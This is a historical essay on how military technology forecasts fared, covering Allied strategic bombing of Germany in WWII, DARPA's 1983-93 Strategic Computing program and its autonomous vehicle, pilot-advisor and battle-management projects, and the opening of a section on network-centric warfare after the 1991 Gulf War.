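The bombing itself was accurate, but it damaged about a tenth of the machines. Allied analysts estimated that it had destroyed more than half of Germany's capacity to make bearings, and General Henry Arnold, who commanded the American air forces, told reporters, "Now we have got Schweinfurt." The Eighth did not go back for four months, during which the Germans dispersed the industry, drew on stocks and redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing.

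After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987) examined the plants' records and found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production. The American government had set up the Survey in November 1944, with an authorized staff of more than a thousand civilians and military personnel. Its investigators followed the armies into Germany, where they collected official records and questioned Hitler's surviving ministers and generals. The Survey's summary reports date from 1945 and 1946, and the American air force reprinted them in 1987.

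More than three-quarters of the bombers reached the target at Schweinfurt, so the raid did not quite refute Baldwin's claim that the bomber will always get through. But the inference that airmen had drawn from his claim failed, because a force that loses one aircraft in five on each raid can't come back often enough to matter.

### Long-range escorts

The remedy was the long-range escort that Portal had ruled out in 1941. Before February 1944 the P-47 could not escort the bombers in force much beyond 300 miles. The P-38, which began operations the day after Schweinfurt, could go 520 miles. The P-51 Mustang joined it in December, and by March 1944 extra fuel tanks allowed it to go as far as the bombers were likely to fly and beat the German fighters there.

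In early 1944 American commanders also stopped requiring the escorts to stay close to the bombers and ordered them to seek out German fighters and fight them at every opportunity. The pilots claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 German fighters in each of the first three months of that year. Those claims may have been as inflated as the gunners' had been, but German generals told the Survey that the Luftwaffe had only 80 operational aircraft with which to oppose the Normandy landings on 6 June.

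The RAF had tried something similar in 1941, when it sent escorted bombers over northern France, hoping to draw German fighters into battle. The Germans mostly declined because they did not need to defend those targets. But they had to protect their aircraft factories, so when American bombers attacked these in 1944, the Luftwaffe came up to fight and the Mustangs could destroy it. Bombing the factories did the Luftwaffe much less damage. The Americans dropped 3,636 tons on them in the last week of February, yet Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. Pilots were harder to replace than aircraft, and before long Germany had little fuel to train new ones.

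### German production until the summer of 1944

German aircraft output kept rising as the bombing grew heavier, as did the output of German war industry as a whole. The wartime statistician Rolf Wagenführ compiled a monthly index of war production, *Wagenführs Index der Rüstungsproduktion*, in which the average of January and February 1942 equals 100.

| Month | Arms output | The bombing at that time |
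|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | 103 | Small night raids |
| December 1942 | 181 | Larger night raids; few American attacks |
| March 1943 | 216 | RAF opens its campaign against the Ruhr |
| February 1944 | 231 | Escorted American attacks on aircraft factories |
| July 1944 | 322 | Oil plants under attack since May |
| December 1944 | 263 | Railways and canals under heavy attack since September |
| January 1945 | 227 | Transport attacks continue as the front closes in |

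German arms output tripled between January 1942 and July 1944, despite Allied bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed this to slack in an economy that Hitler had planned around short wars. Much of German industry still worked a single shift and had spare machinery, which, in the Survey's account, Albert Speer put to use after becoming armaments minister in early 1942. The historians Richard Overy and Adam Tooze later argued that Germany had mobilised hard from the start of the war, which would leave less slack to absorb the damage and make the growth harder to explain.

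The RAF's raids on cities did little to stop German production. The Survey's staff studied ten German cities and found that production usually fell moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks, because most factories stood on the outskirts and the bombs fell on the centre. The RAF's raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 caused an exceptional shock. They burned the city, destroying about a third of its houses and killing some 40,000 people on later estimates. Speer told Hitler that more such attacks might end the war quickly, but the RAF could not repeat the effect, and Hamburg did not bring Germany close to surrender.

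German output rose during the bombing, but it might have risen faster without it. The Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimated that bombing denied Germany about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built about 53,000. If the estimate is right, Germany lost about a quarter of its possible output. The estimate depends on how many aircraft Germany would have built without bombing, which cannot be known from the records.

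### Oil and transport

Allied bombers turned to German oil production on 12 May 1944. Almost all of Germany's aviation fuel came from a small number of plants that made synthetic fuel from coal, and by July American and British bombers had hit every major one. The plants' total fuel output fell from about 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation fuel output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

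The Germans put as many as 350,000 men to work repairing and dispersing the plants. At Leuna, the largest, several thousand men had part of the works running again about ten days after the first raid. The bombers came back on 28 May, and again in July, August and September. Altogether they flew 6,552 sorties in 22 attacks on Leuna and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, half as much again as the Allies dropped on the whole ball-bearing industry. Production at Leuna averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

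By the end of 1944 the fuel shortage was affecting the fighting. The German army attacked in the Ardennes that December counting on captured Allied fuel, and many tank units were lost when they ran out. In early 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that were waiting on the Vistula without petrol. The synthetic fuel plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, so bombing them reduced the supply of explosives, and factories began adding rock salt to the explosive in shells.

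From September the Allies hit the German railways and canals just as hard. Weekly freight car loadings on the railways fell from about 900,000 in August to 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945, after which the railways kept no useful statistics. Most German industry ran on coal from the Ruhr, and by February almost none was getting out. The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. On 15 March Speer told Hitler to expect economic collapse within four to eight weeks.

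The bombing of Germany gives some support to the idea of a threshold. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs there in 1943 and 481,400 in the second half of 1944 alone, more than six times as much per month, and the effect on the economy grew by much more. Repair crews could keep up with the damage only below a certain rate of attack. But reaching that rate depended on control of the air, which the Allies won with escort fighters that the interwar theorists had thought unnecessary, and on learning which targets to hit and hitting them repeatedly. This took years, which none of the interwar theories of a short war allowed for.

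The Allies never tested the Tactical School's pre-war proposal to attack electric power. They debated it at length but left German power stations off the list of main targets, believing that the national grid could make up for losses in any one area. The Survey found that this belief was wrong. German officials had been short of power throughout the war and feared that the Allies would notice. Destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's capacity, though it is unclear whether the Allies could have kept that many out of action, given how much effort the attacks on Leuna alone had taken.

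### "Allied air power was decisive"

The Survey concluded that "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe." Webster and Frankland similarly called the British and American bombers "of decisive importance" in Germany's defeat. *BDA* (Ehlers 2005), a dissertation on Allied air intelligence, applied the same phrase to the campaigns against oil, German transport, and French and Belgian railways.

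None of them meant what Douhet meant. The Survey counted air power's part in defeating German submarines, protecting the invasion and supporting the armies, as well as the bombing of Germany. It noted that Allied troops overran the front lines before the economic collapse had fully reached them. In the stricter sense used here, strategic bombing did not decide the war against Germany.

The collapse also had other causes. Germany's monthly steel output fell by about 1,570,000 tons between July and December 1944, and the loss of territory to the Allied armies accounted for 490,000 tons of that. The Soviet army took the Romanian oilfields in August. The Survey believed that by early 1945 Germany would have had to stop fighting within a few months even without an invasion. That may be true, but nobody can check it, and by then German armies had been losing men and ground for two years.

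In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the American political scientist Robert Pape asked whether air attack can make a government give in, which is the question closest to Douhet's. He distinguished punishment, which means hurting civilians until their leaders relent, from denial, which means convincing those leaders that their military plans cannot work. He concluded that punishment almost never succeeds. Germany is strong evidence for this, since its government fought on until Soviet troops were in the middle of Berlin.

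Tooze makes the best case for the city raids in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). He argues that the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr between March and July 1943 stopped the growth of German arms production, because factories across the country depended on the region's coal, steel and components. He thinks Harris then wasted this success by moving on to Berlin. Wagenführ's index partly supports Tooze's argument, as it rose by only 7 percent in the eleven months after March 1943, having risen by about three-quarters during 1942.

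But the Survey found a much smaller effect in the Ruhr. It put the loss of steel at about 10 percent, and steelmakers attributed more of the lost output in 1943 to air-raid alerts than to bomb damage. American raids on aircraft factories also held production down that autumn. Output then rose by 39 percent between February and July 1944, as the bombing grew heavier. Tooze is probably right that the Ruhr raids hurt more than the Survey thought, but it is harder to accept that they alone stopped the growth, or that more of them would have won the war.

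Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that counting tanks and factories misses most of the effect. He says Germany put far more of its production into the air and sea war than into the land battles in the east, so Allied air and sea power destroyed or tied down most of what Germany could make. The Survey put the air force's share of German war production at 40 percent. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) cites testimony from a post-war interrogation that anti-aircraft guns made up about 30 percent of all guns produced in 1944, and that radar and signals equipment for use against the bombers took 50 to 55 percent of the electrical industry's arms capacity.

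These are large numbers, and I find this the most persuasive argument for bombing's importance.

But the bombers were expensive too. The Survey put the air forces' share of British war production at 40 to 50 percent, at least as high as Germany's. In the United States, according to Meilinger (2011), *The USSBS' Eye on Europe*, heavy bombers took $9.2 billion of the $183 billion spent on armaments, or 5 percent, but that covers only the aircraft and leaves out crews, fuel, bombs, airfields and escorts. The Allies had the larger economies, so even an equal exchange of resources favoured them.

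Overy became more critical of bombing over time. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995) he gave it a good deal of credit, citing German officials who estimated in January 1945 that the previous year's output had fallen short of plan by 35 percent for tanks and 31 percent for aircraft. In *The Bombing War* (2013), which covers the whole European campaign, including the German raids on Britain and the Soviet Union, he judged that bombing had largely failed to wreck industry and break morale as its planners intended. He thought its most useful results were the defeat of the Luftwaffe and the drain on German resources, which were by-products of the campaign.

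The historians agree on most of the figures but disagree about how Germany would have used the guns, aircraft and workers if the Allies had not bombed it. The wartime records provide only partial evidence on this.

The forecast about morale was wrong, even though the bombing was far heavier than the forecasters had imagined. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), 1,360,000 tons of bombs fell inside Germany, more than thirty times the 42,000 tons that would have caused two million British casualties by the pre-war calculation. The bombs killed about 305,000 people and wounded 780,000, less than one casualty per ton, and left 7.5 million homeless. Many of those tons fell on railways and oil plants rather than crowded streets, so the rate is not directly comparable with London's.

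Bombing demoralized German civilians. The Survey's interviewers found that people had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and wanted the war to end more than anything. Douhet had expected bombed civilians to force their government to make peace, but the Germans had no means of doing so in a police state, and they mostly kept going to work. The British, who could have voted or protested, did not turn against the war either, though they faced a much lighter attack.

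The forecast about speed was also wrong. The British offensive began in May 1940, but the German economy did not start to collapse until the autumn of 1944, when Allied armies were already at the border and the war still had months to run. The claim that attacks on an economy could cripple a modern army held up, at least in conventional war before the atomic bomb. But the attacks did so late and with the help of the armies, and the American and British air forces lost some 158,000 airmen and more than 40,000 aircraft.

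## What did DARPA's Strategic Computing program promise and deliver?

In 1983, managers at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) expected to build, in about ten years, computers that could see, understand speech, make plans and advise soldiers in battle. The airmen of the 1920s and 1930s already had aircraft and guessed at what large numbers of them would do to a country, whereas DARPA was forecasting machines that did not yet exist.

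The program cost $1,000,417,775.68 from 1983 to 1993, according to DARPA figures that Roland and Shiman obtained through a freedom of information request. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew the funding before they finished and never gave them all the promised access to its records. Later writers rely heavily on their book, so their agreement with it is not always independent confirmation.

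### Why the program began in 1983

Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were all ready to advance. Engineers could put hundreds of thousands of transistors on one chip. Computer architects had workable designs for parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. AI researchers had expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. Kahn believed that combining advances in these fields could produce intelligent machines. He also believed that budget cuts had left university computer scientists short of money since the mid-1970s.

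Strategic Computing became affordable because Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, wanted to spend more on defence, and on military research in particular. The increase was large, though smaller than the near doubling in one year that Roland and Shiman describe. John Alic's 2003 review of their book, *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the rise from 1981 to 1982 at 18 percent, or 9 percent after inflation.

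Then in 1982 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a program to build computers for AI. Japan's exports had grown quickly in the 1970s, the United States was in recession, and many members of Congress found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union. The Falklands War that year showed how vulnerable a modern navy was to guided missiles. According to Salisbury, a panel of Pentagon advisers had already ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to make a tenfold difference to defence in the 1990s.

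These events explain why Congress was willing to fund the program in 1983, but they were not evidence that machine intelligence was close. To judge how close it was, DARPA relied on the opinions of the researchers and managers who would receive the money.

### Kahn and Cooper

Kahn wanted to fund a broad base of technology and see which uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress and the armed services would never buy a "technology base". He wanted to promise particular military systems by particular dates and let the need for those systems guide the research. People in the program called Kahn's approach "push" and Cooper's "pull".

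Kahn's office wrote a first version of the plan in May 1983 that treated military applications as a possible result of wider research. Congress insisted on concrete objectives and milestones before releasing money, and the October 1983 version put the applications first. Kahn disliked this change. He thought that nobody could schedule discoveries and that Cooper was copying NASA, which works towards one defined target at a time.

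Cooper gave the job of defining the applications to Clinton Kelly, an engineer at DARPA who had been funding unusual machines, including a robot that could do backflips. There were three applications, one for each service:

- The Autonomous Land Vehicle, for the Army, would scout a battlefield without a driver.
- The Pilot's Associate, for the Air Force, would advise a fighter pilot in the cockpit.
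- Battle Management, for the Navy, would help commanders to judge what the enemy was doing and plan a response.

Lynn Conway, whom DARPA hired to run the program, combined Kahn's research agenda and Cooper's timetable in one document but did not settle the quarrel. Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long.

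Cooper was probably right about Congress. But his applications turned a request for research money into a forecast that people could check.

### The plan of October 1983

DARPA's plan began from a weakness in existing computers. It described a radar that, in a recent conflict, was supposed to lock on to aircraft and follow them automatically. The enemy had the same radar and found a way to beat it. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer jittered around the centre of the group until it lost all four. The solution was simple, but the troops at the radar could not program it in. Programmers had to recreate the situation at home, rewrite the software and fly it out, which took several days.

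Expert systems were supposed to fix this rigidity, because people could change the rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics. The planners called progress in this field perhaps the most stunning of the recent advances, and wrote that some expert systems already matched capable people at analysing a situation.

DARPA's planners made a threshold argument. They wrote that existing computers gave commanders only limited help, and that this would improve only if future computers reached a new "quantum" level of capability. They expected "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" beyond that level, and thought the new computers "could fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts". DARPA forecast a military revolution that would help outnumbered American forces hold off massed attacks, and so make a major war less likely. This was a weaker claim than Douhet's, because DARPA did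 not promise that the machines would win a war by themselves.

The planners drew the program as a pyramid:

1. The bottom layer was infrastructure, meaning networks, research computers and services that could make a new chip quickly.
2. Above it came microelectronics, in silicon and in gallium arsenide, a material that resists radiation better.
3. The chips would go into new computer architectures, most of them parallel.
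4. These machines would run the AI software, which covered vision, speech, natural language, navigation, planning and expert systems.
5. The software would serve the three military applications, and the whole would give the country a broad base of machine intelligence.

In 1984 DARPA split the work into twelve programs, four of them in AI. According to Salisbury, each AI program supported at least one application. Vision served the autonomous vehicle, natural language served Battle Management, speech served Battle Management and the Pilot's Associate, and expert systems served all three. A general-purpose expert system was to be the last step before machine intelligence. Some observers worried at the time that the program depended on breakthroughs arriving on schedule, and that a delay in one layer would hold up every layer above it.

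The table compares some of the program's numerical targets, collected by the research-policy group Good Science Project, with the state of the art when work began.

| Capability | Target | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the vehicle | 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, in a box about four feet on each side | 30 to 40 million a second on conventional machines |
| Speech understanding | 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place, in real time | About 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room, the goal of a DARPA project of 1971-76 |
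| Vehicle performance | More than 30 miles (about 50 km) in one trip, at up to almost 40 miles an hour (about 60 km/h) | 1 km at walking pace, in the first demonstration in 1985 |

The vehicle's computer therefore had to be about 250 to 3,300 times as fast as an ordinary one. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, with annual spending rising from $50 million in the first year to $150 million in the third.

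### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA chose the vehicle mainly because it would require advances in computer vision. The Army saw no need for a robotic scout and committed no money to it. DARPA had paid for research on image understanding since the mid-1970s, but the researchers had rarely had to make their methods work outdoors. To set the vehicle's milestones, Kelly asked several of them what it could do and by when. He thought their answers far too cautious and added about 20 percent. They objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, still thought the program "a real stretch".

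Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won a $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, and the University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. A video camera on the roof filmed the road. One program looked for edges in each image, calculated where the centre of the road ran and built a three-dimensional model of the scene. A second program compared the new model with the previous ones. If the new model looked implausible, the vehicle followed a path worked out from the earlier images.

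In the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle followed about 1,000 metres of empty road at about 3.6 km/h. It steered by current images for about 85 percent of the way and by its stored model for the rest, because it often moved faster than it could process images. In November it used a laser range finder and a digital map of the track to complete a course with a sharp bend and a T-junction at up to 10 km/h. During 1986 it reached 20 km/h on a 10 km track with junctions and some obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route its software had chosen, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks.

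By 1986 the vehicle had reached about a third of the required speed and a fifth of the required distance, but Martin Marietta had fitted the software to the test track. Changes in light, shadow or the state of the road made the vehicle behave differently from day to day. The engineers had hoped for one method that would cover most conditions, but found that they might need a separate one for each. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road and failed in a parking lot.

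The deeper problem was computer vision. Cameras and computers could deliver millions of data points, but Roland and Shiman write that no algorithm could consistently turn them into a coherent picture of the scene. Faster processors let the vehicle repeat its calculations more often but did not help it distinguish a shadow from a ditch. Salisbury adds that vision software written for driving could not be reused in a factory.

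The demonstrations made matters worse because preparing for them left the team little time to try new research on the vehicle. The team once ran 400 tests in two months to prepare for one demonstration. After the demonstration of November 1987, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University told them that it was "too much demo-driven" and that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort shopping for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed for researchers, but few of them wanted to use it. One Army officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and white and would make an easy target, although it was built for research. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

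Ohlander had meanwhile backed a second approach. In early 1986 DARPA began paying Carnegie Mellon $1.2 million for two smaller vehicles, called NavLab, so that researchers could work on accuracy before speed. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, published a paper on steering with a neural network that learned from examples of roads rather than following hand-written rules. Good Science Project thinks the Autonomous Land Vehicle may have done more for the underlying technology than the other two applications together. That is plausible, because it showed researchers where their methods failed. But the NavLab work took a different approach from the one DARPA had planned, and led to vehicles that drove long distances only after the program had ended.

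### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force, by contrast, wanted its application, the Pilot's Associate, and its laboratory at Dayton, Ohio, took over most of the project's direction. Contractors' studies concluded that the system needed five expert systems, one each to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation outside, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million for an air-to-air version and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground version. Each company paid half of its own development costs because it hoped the work would help it win the contract for the next American fighter.

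Lockheed demonstrated its system in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, six times too long for real-time use.

That shortfall worried the managers very little because Lockheed had not run much of the software on the fastest machines available, and the planners expected parallel computers to close the gap from about 1990. Computing power did improve roughly as they had forecast. The Air Force was pleased enough with the demonstration to aim for a system that could fly in real aircraft within three years. After a second success in November 1989, it moved the project into further development.

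The project ended for other reasons. Each expert system pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers partly solved this with a "plan and goal graph", a model of what the pilot was trying to do that the software could check its suggestions against. But the system could not recognise certain enemy manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions, and by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit. Two Air Force officers who worked on the project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote in 1991 that the design had often needed technology that did not exist.

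This had not shown up in the simulation, which tested whether the software could give good advice, at any speed, in a situation its developers had prepared. A fighter pilot needs good advice about what an opponent has just done, and faster processors did not provide it.

### Battle Management

The Navy's project did produce something that officers used. DARPA divided Battle Management into three parts: one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, one for aircraft carrier groups and one for land warfare. The Pearl Harbor team installed its computers in 1985 in a room near the operations centre. The test room received the same data as headquarters, but the team had isolated the room so that a mistake there could not affect real ships. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it.

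The first expert system arrived in June 1986 and helped staff track ships across the Pacific and their readiness. It cut some planning tasks from fifteen hours to as little as ninety minutes. Users could question it in ordinary English through IRUS, a program from the research company BBN with a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words, including naval operations terms. The carrier version went to sea for six months in 1986, although it could not yet run in real time. Most of its developers at Carnegie Mellon lacked security clearances, so they worked with invented data and delivered a new version twice a year.

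According to Roland and Shiman, the Navy got two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. The tenfold saving in staff time is valuable, and more believable than most results because the Navy measured it on its own data. But the Navy application was also the most modest of the three. The software had to organise records about the Navy's own ships, so it did not have to deal with deliberate deception. The plan had also promised help in judging the enemy's intentions and choosing how to strike, and there is little evidence that the Navy got much of this.

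### Why expert systems stayed narrow

All three applications depended on expert systems, and the hope of a general one came from a real discovery at Stanford University. Researchers there began DENDRAL in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. In the 1970s they built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. MYCIN's designers kept the medical rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied them. Removing the rules left a "shell" that other people could fill with their own. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes the commercial boom that followed in the 1980s.

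A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The engine chains rules together, using the conclusion of one to satisfy a condition of the next. Real evidence is uncertain, so the system also needs a way to calculate how far to trust a conclusion that rests on several uncertain ones. Large problems need several groups of rules, and programmers let these groups share partial results through a "blackboard", a database that each group could read and add to. DARPA wanted one shell that did all of this for any subject.

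DARPA paid two young companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop expert-system shells. They could build many of the pieces, but nobody got chaining, methods for handling uncertainty and blackboards to work together in one general shell. Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office in 1985, doubted that anyone would. He saw that a system built for one setting was hard to use in another. A shell's reasoning methods can be reused, but each new subject needs its own knowledge, which somebody must get from experts and write down.

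Even within one subject, expert systems were "brittle", as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it. A small change in knowledge or practice could make a program useless, because it had no general understanding to fall back on. Researchers suspected that preventing this would require writing down enormous amounts of common sense. Combining systems also multiplied the possible conflicts between rules, a problem the Pilot's Associate ran into. With 100 rules, there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and with 1,000 rules there are nearly 500,000.

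DARPA's planners wanted machines that could cope with the unexpected, but they chose expert systems, which were weakest at this because their rules cover only what their authors have thought of. In DARPA's own radar example, an expert system would have let the troops add a rule about groups of four aircraft within hours instead of waiting days for new software. But they would still have lost the first four aircraft, and the first group to try the next trick.

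Expert systems survived, with more than 12,000 in use by 1997, and many saved companies money on narrow tasks. The National Research Council suggests that they disappointed people partly because their name implied more ability than they had.

### What worked

Speech recognition did best of the AI programs. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 percent accuracy. Roland and Shiman judge that speech and natural language met or exceeded their 1983 goals.

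Speech recognition succeeded with a statistical method, the "hidden Markov model". It treats speech as a sequence of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly, and calculates which words most probably produced the recording. James Baker had brought the technique to speech at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1970s, while most of his colleagues were trying to give computers the rules of English and the context of the conversation. According to the National Research Council, mathematicians and statisticians contributed more to the best speech products than traditional AI did. Speech recognition therefore reached its targets largely without the rule-based approach that had impressed DARPA.

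DARPA also tested speech recognition differently from vision. An earlier speech project had ended in 1976 amid arguments about whether the researchers had met their goals, because nobody had agreed on the tests in advance. This time DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards ran yearly evaluations in which every group worked on the same material, and groups quickly copied whatever scored best. Critics thought this narrowed the range of ideas. But the tests used unfamiliar recordings, which made them harder to game than the vision program's drives along a familiar road.

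Parallel computing was the most visible success in hardware. Stephen Squires, who managed the architecture work, backed several designs, including Intel's Touchstone and Danny Hillis's Connection Machine, which Thinking Machines sold. These showed that computers with very many processors could do useful work, but they were hard to program and suited only certain problems. Alic notes that 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company later went bankrupt as a hardware maker.

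The least glamorous part of the pyramid included MOSIS, a service that Kahn had funded before the program began and that lasted well. University researchers could send in a chip design and receive a working chip, so students could test ideas that only large companies had been able to try. MOSIS never became a business, and DARPA went on supporting it as a public good. But DARPA also bought researchers expensive computers built for LISP, the main AI programming language, just as cheaper general workstations were overtaking them, and the market for LISP machines collapsed.

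The boldest claim of success is that DART, a program American forces used to plan the movement of military cargo in the 1991 Gulf War, helped enough to justify everything Strategic Computing spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without saying who made it. It is usually traced to DARPA, which had an interest in justifying its own spending.

According to the National Research Council's tables, federal AI funding from 1984 to 1988 was about $435 million higher with Strategic Computing included than without it. That figure may count some hardware as AI, but it also leaves out the program's last five years. For the claim about DART to hold, this one planning tool would have had to be worth several hundred million dollars in a single war. That is possible, given the cost of moving half a million troops and their equipment, but without a published calculation the claim is a boast by an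 interested party. DART was also a narrow planning aid, like the Navy's systems, and it made the existing way of fighting more efficient.

### Critics and cuts

Computer scientists had attacked the program from the start. Severo Ornstein, a founder of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and his co-authors wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 that it combined "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the exaggeration usual in scientific proposals. The group also feared autonomous weapons and suspected that the program would supply the computers for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against nuclear missiles.

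The suspicion was reasonable, since DARPA's planners had named missile defence as a case that would need almost complete reliance on automated systems. But Roland and Shiman found no evidence of the link. Cooper distrusted the missile shield and gave up $400 million and his gallium arsenide work to get it out of DARPA. The critics' technical forecast was much more accurate. They doubted that the promised machines would work, and the autonomous weapons they feared did not appear, largely because those doubts were justified.

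Opinion was divided at the time. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in the leading computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, called the program ambitious and perhaps overscheduled, "but basically sound".

At the end of 1985 Congress cut $47.5 million from DARPA's budget, and a new law required automatic cuts across the government. Reagan exempted the missile shield, so programs such as Strategic Computing lost more. Amarel spent much of his two years trying to get funds restored. The cuts probably delayed the work, but they do not explain the main failures well. Funding for vision research had risen from $2-3 million a year to $8-9 million, and the Pilot's Associate had a willing customer and contractors who shared the cost.

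Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took charge of the computing office in late 1987, made the decisive cuts. He thought it absurd to plan advances in something as complicated as machine intelligence, and compared the program to a swimmer fighting the current. He preferred to wait until a technology looked promising and then fund it. Expert systems did not look promising to him, so he withdrew their funding and backed parallel computing.

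The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a lagging component that holds back a whole technical system. The usual response is to concentrate effort on that component until it catches up, and DARPA's 1983 plan implied that it would do so. Schwartz instead cut support for expert systems, which Cooper's applications could not work without. No one can prove whether more money would have rescued expert systems, but the difficulties that Amarel and McCarthy described were already visible, and Schwartz's judgement looks sound. He gave up on the forecast before DARPA publicly abandoned it.

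DARPA's managers wrote but never released a plan for a second phase, in which "machine intelligence" no longer had its own layer of the pyramid. After 1988 they stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in annual reports and testimony to Congress. The budget line continued to receive money until 1993, increasingly for high-performance computing, meaning fast calculation for scientific problems such as weather prediction.

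### "Failed for want of connection"

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". The chips had to work in the new computers, the computers had to run the AI software, and the software had to serve a military user, but these connections were made only in some cases. Carnegie Mellon's third NavLab vehicle used an ordinary commercial laptop that the program had not paid for.

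The phrase is apt, but it makes the failure sound more organisational than it was. Better management could not have connected a general vision system or a general expert system to anything, because neither existed. Roland and Shiman come close to saying this when they compare the program with the Apollo spacecraft. Apollo's engineers had all their components in hand or within reach, so money and organisation could fix any that lagged behind. Strategic Computing's components still had to be invented, and Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have connected them in advance.

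They nevertheless think that the program probably spent its money as effectively as any government research program, and more effectively than most. It trained researchers, supported a generation of parallel computers and brought speech recognition close to the market. Alic agrees that calling the program a failure would be misleading. Salisbury is harsher, and replies that the program still failed even if something valuable was salvaged from it.

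They are judging different things. The program produced a respectable amount of research for a billion dollars over ten years, though some of the best results came from work that had begun before 1983 and might have continued on Kahn's terms for less money. The plan failed as a forecast. Congress had paid for a driverless scout, an electronic co-pilot and an adviser to admirals, but received a useful version of only the adviser. Because DARPA never built the machine intelligence it had planned, the program did not test the claim that such intelligence would transform war.

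No one in authority compared the program's results with its promises. In 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, noticed that DARPA had quietly turned the program into a different one. By then DARPA had spent the money, and Congress did not ask how it had been spent.

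## What did network-centric warfare promise, and what happened when it was tried?

While DARPA was planning Strategic Computing, Soviet officers were worrying about Assault Breaker, a more modest DARPA program begun in 1978. It was meant to use an airborne radar to find Soviet tanks far behind the front, and missiles to scatter small guided bombs over them. Soviet writers called such a pairing of sensor and weapon a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In May 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that accurate long-range weapons and new electronic control systems would multiply the destructive power of conventional arms at least tenfold, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction in their effect.

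Soviet theorists spoke of a "military-technical revolution". Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had his staff study their work, and in 1992 Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on that staff, wrote the office's first full assessment of the idea. Marshall came to prefer "revolution in military affairs" because he thought new organisations and ways of operating mattered as much as the technology. He compared the early 1990s with the early 1920s, when armies had tanks and aircraft but had not worked out how to use them.

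On that view the revolution was perhaps twenty years away. The Gulf War persuaded many other people that it had already arrived.

### The Gulf War as proof

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition bombed the Iraqi forces from 17 January 1991 and then drove them out in a ground campaign of 100 hours. Of 795,000 coalition troops, 240 died in the attack, or about one in 3,300. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, put this at less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a famously one-sided victory. (He is a different author from Tami Davis Biddle, the historian of bombing.)

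Nobody had expected losses in 1991 to be so low. The best published forecast was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official ones were reportedly more than 200 times too high. British planners had also overestimated casualties before 1939, but the 1991 error had the opposite effect on opinion. People looked for a major cause to explain the surprise, and the obvious candidate was the guided bombs and stealth aircraft they had watched on television. Rochlin and Demchak wrote soon after the war of "widespread cheering" for high-tech systems.

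The Chinese military drew much the same conclusion. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents on the war mention the quality of soldiers but mainly stress joint operations and the revolution in military affairs, an idea taken from American analysts.

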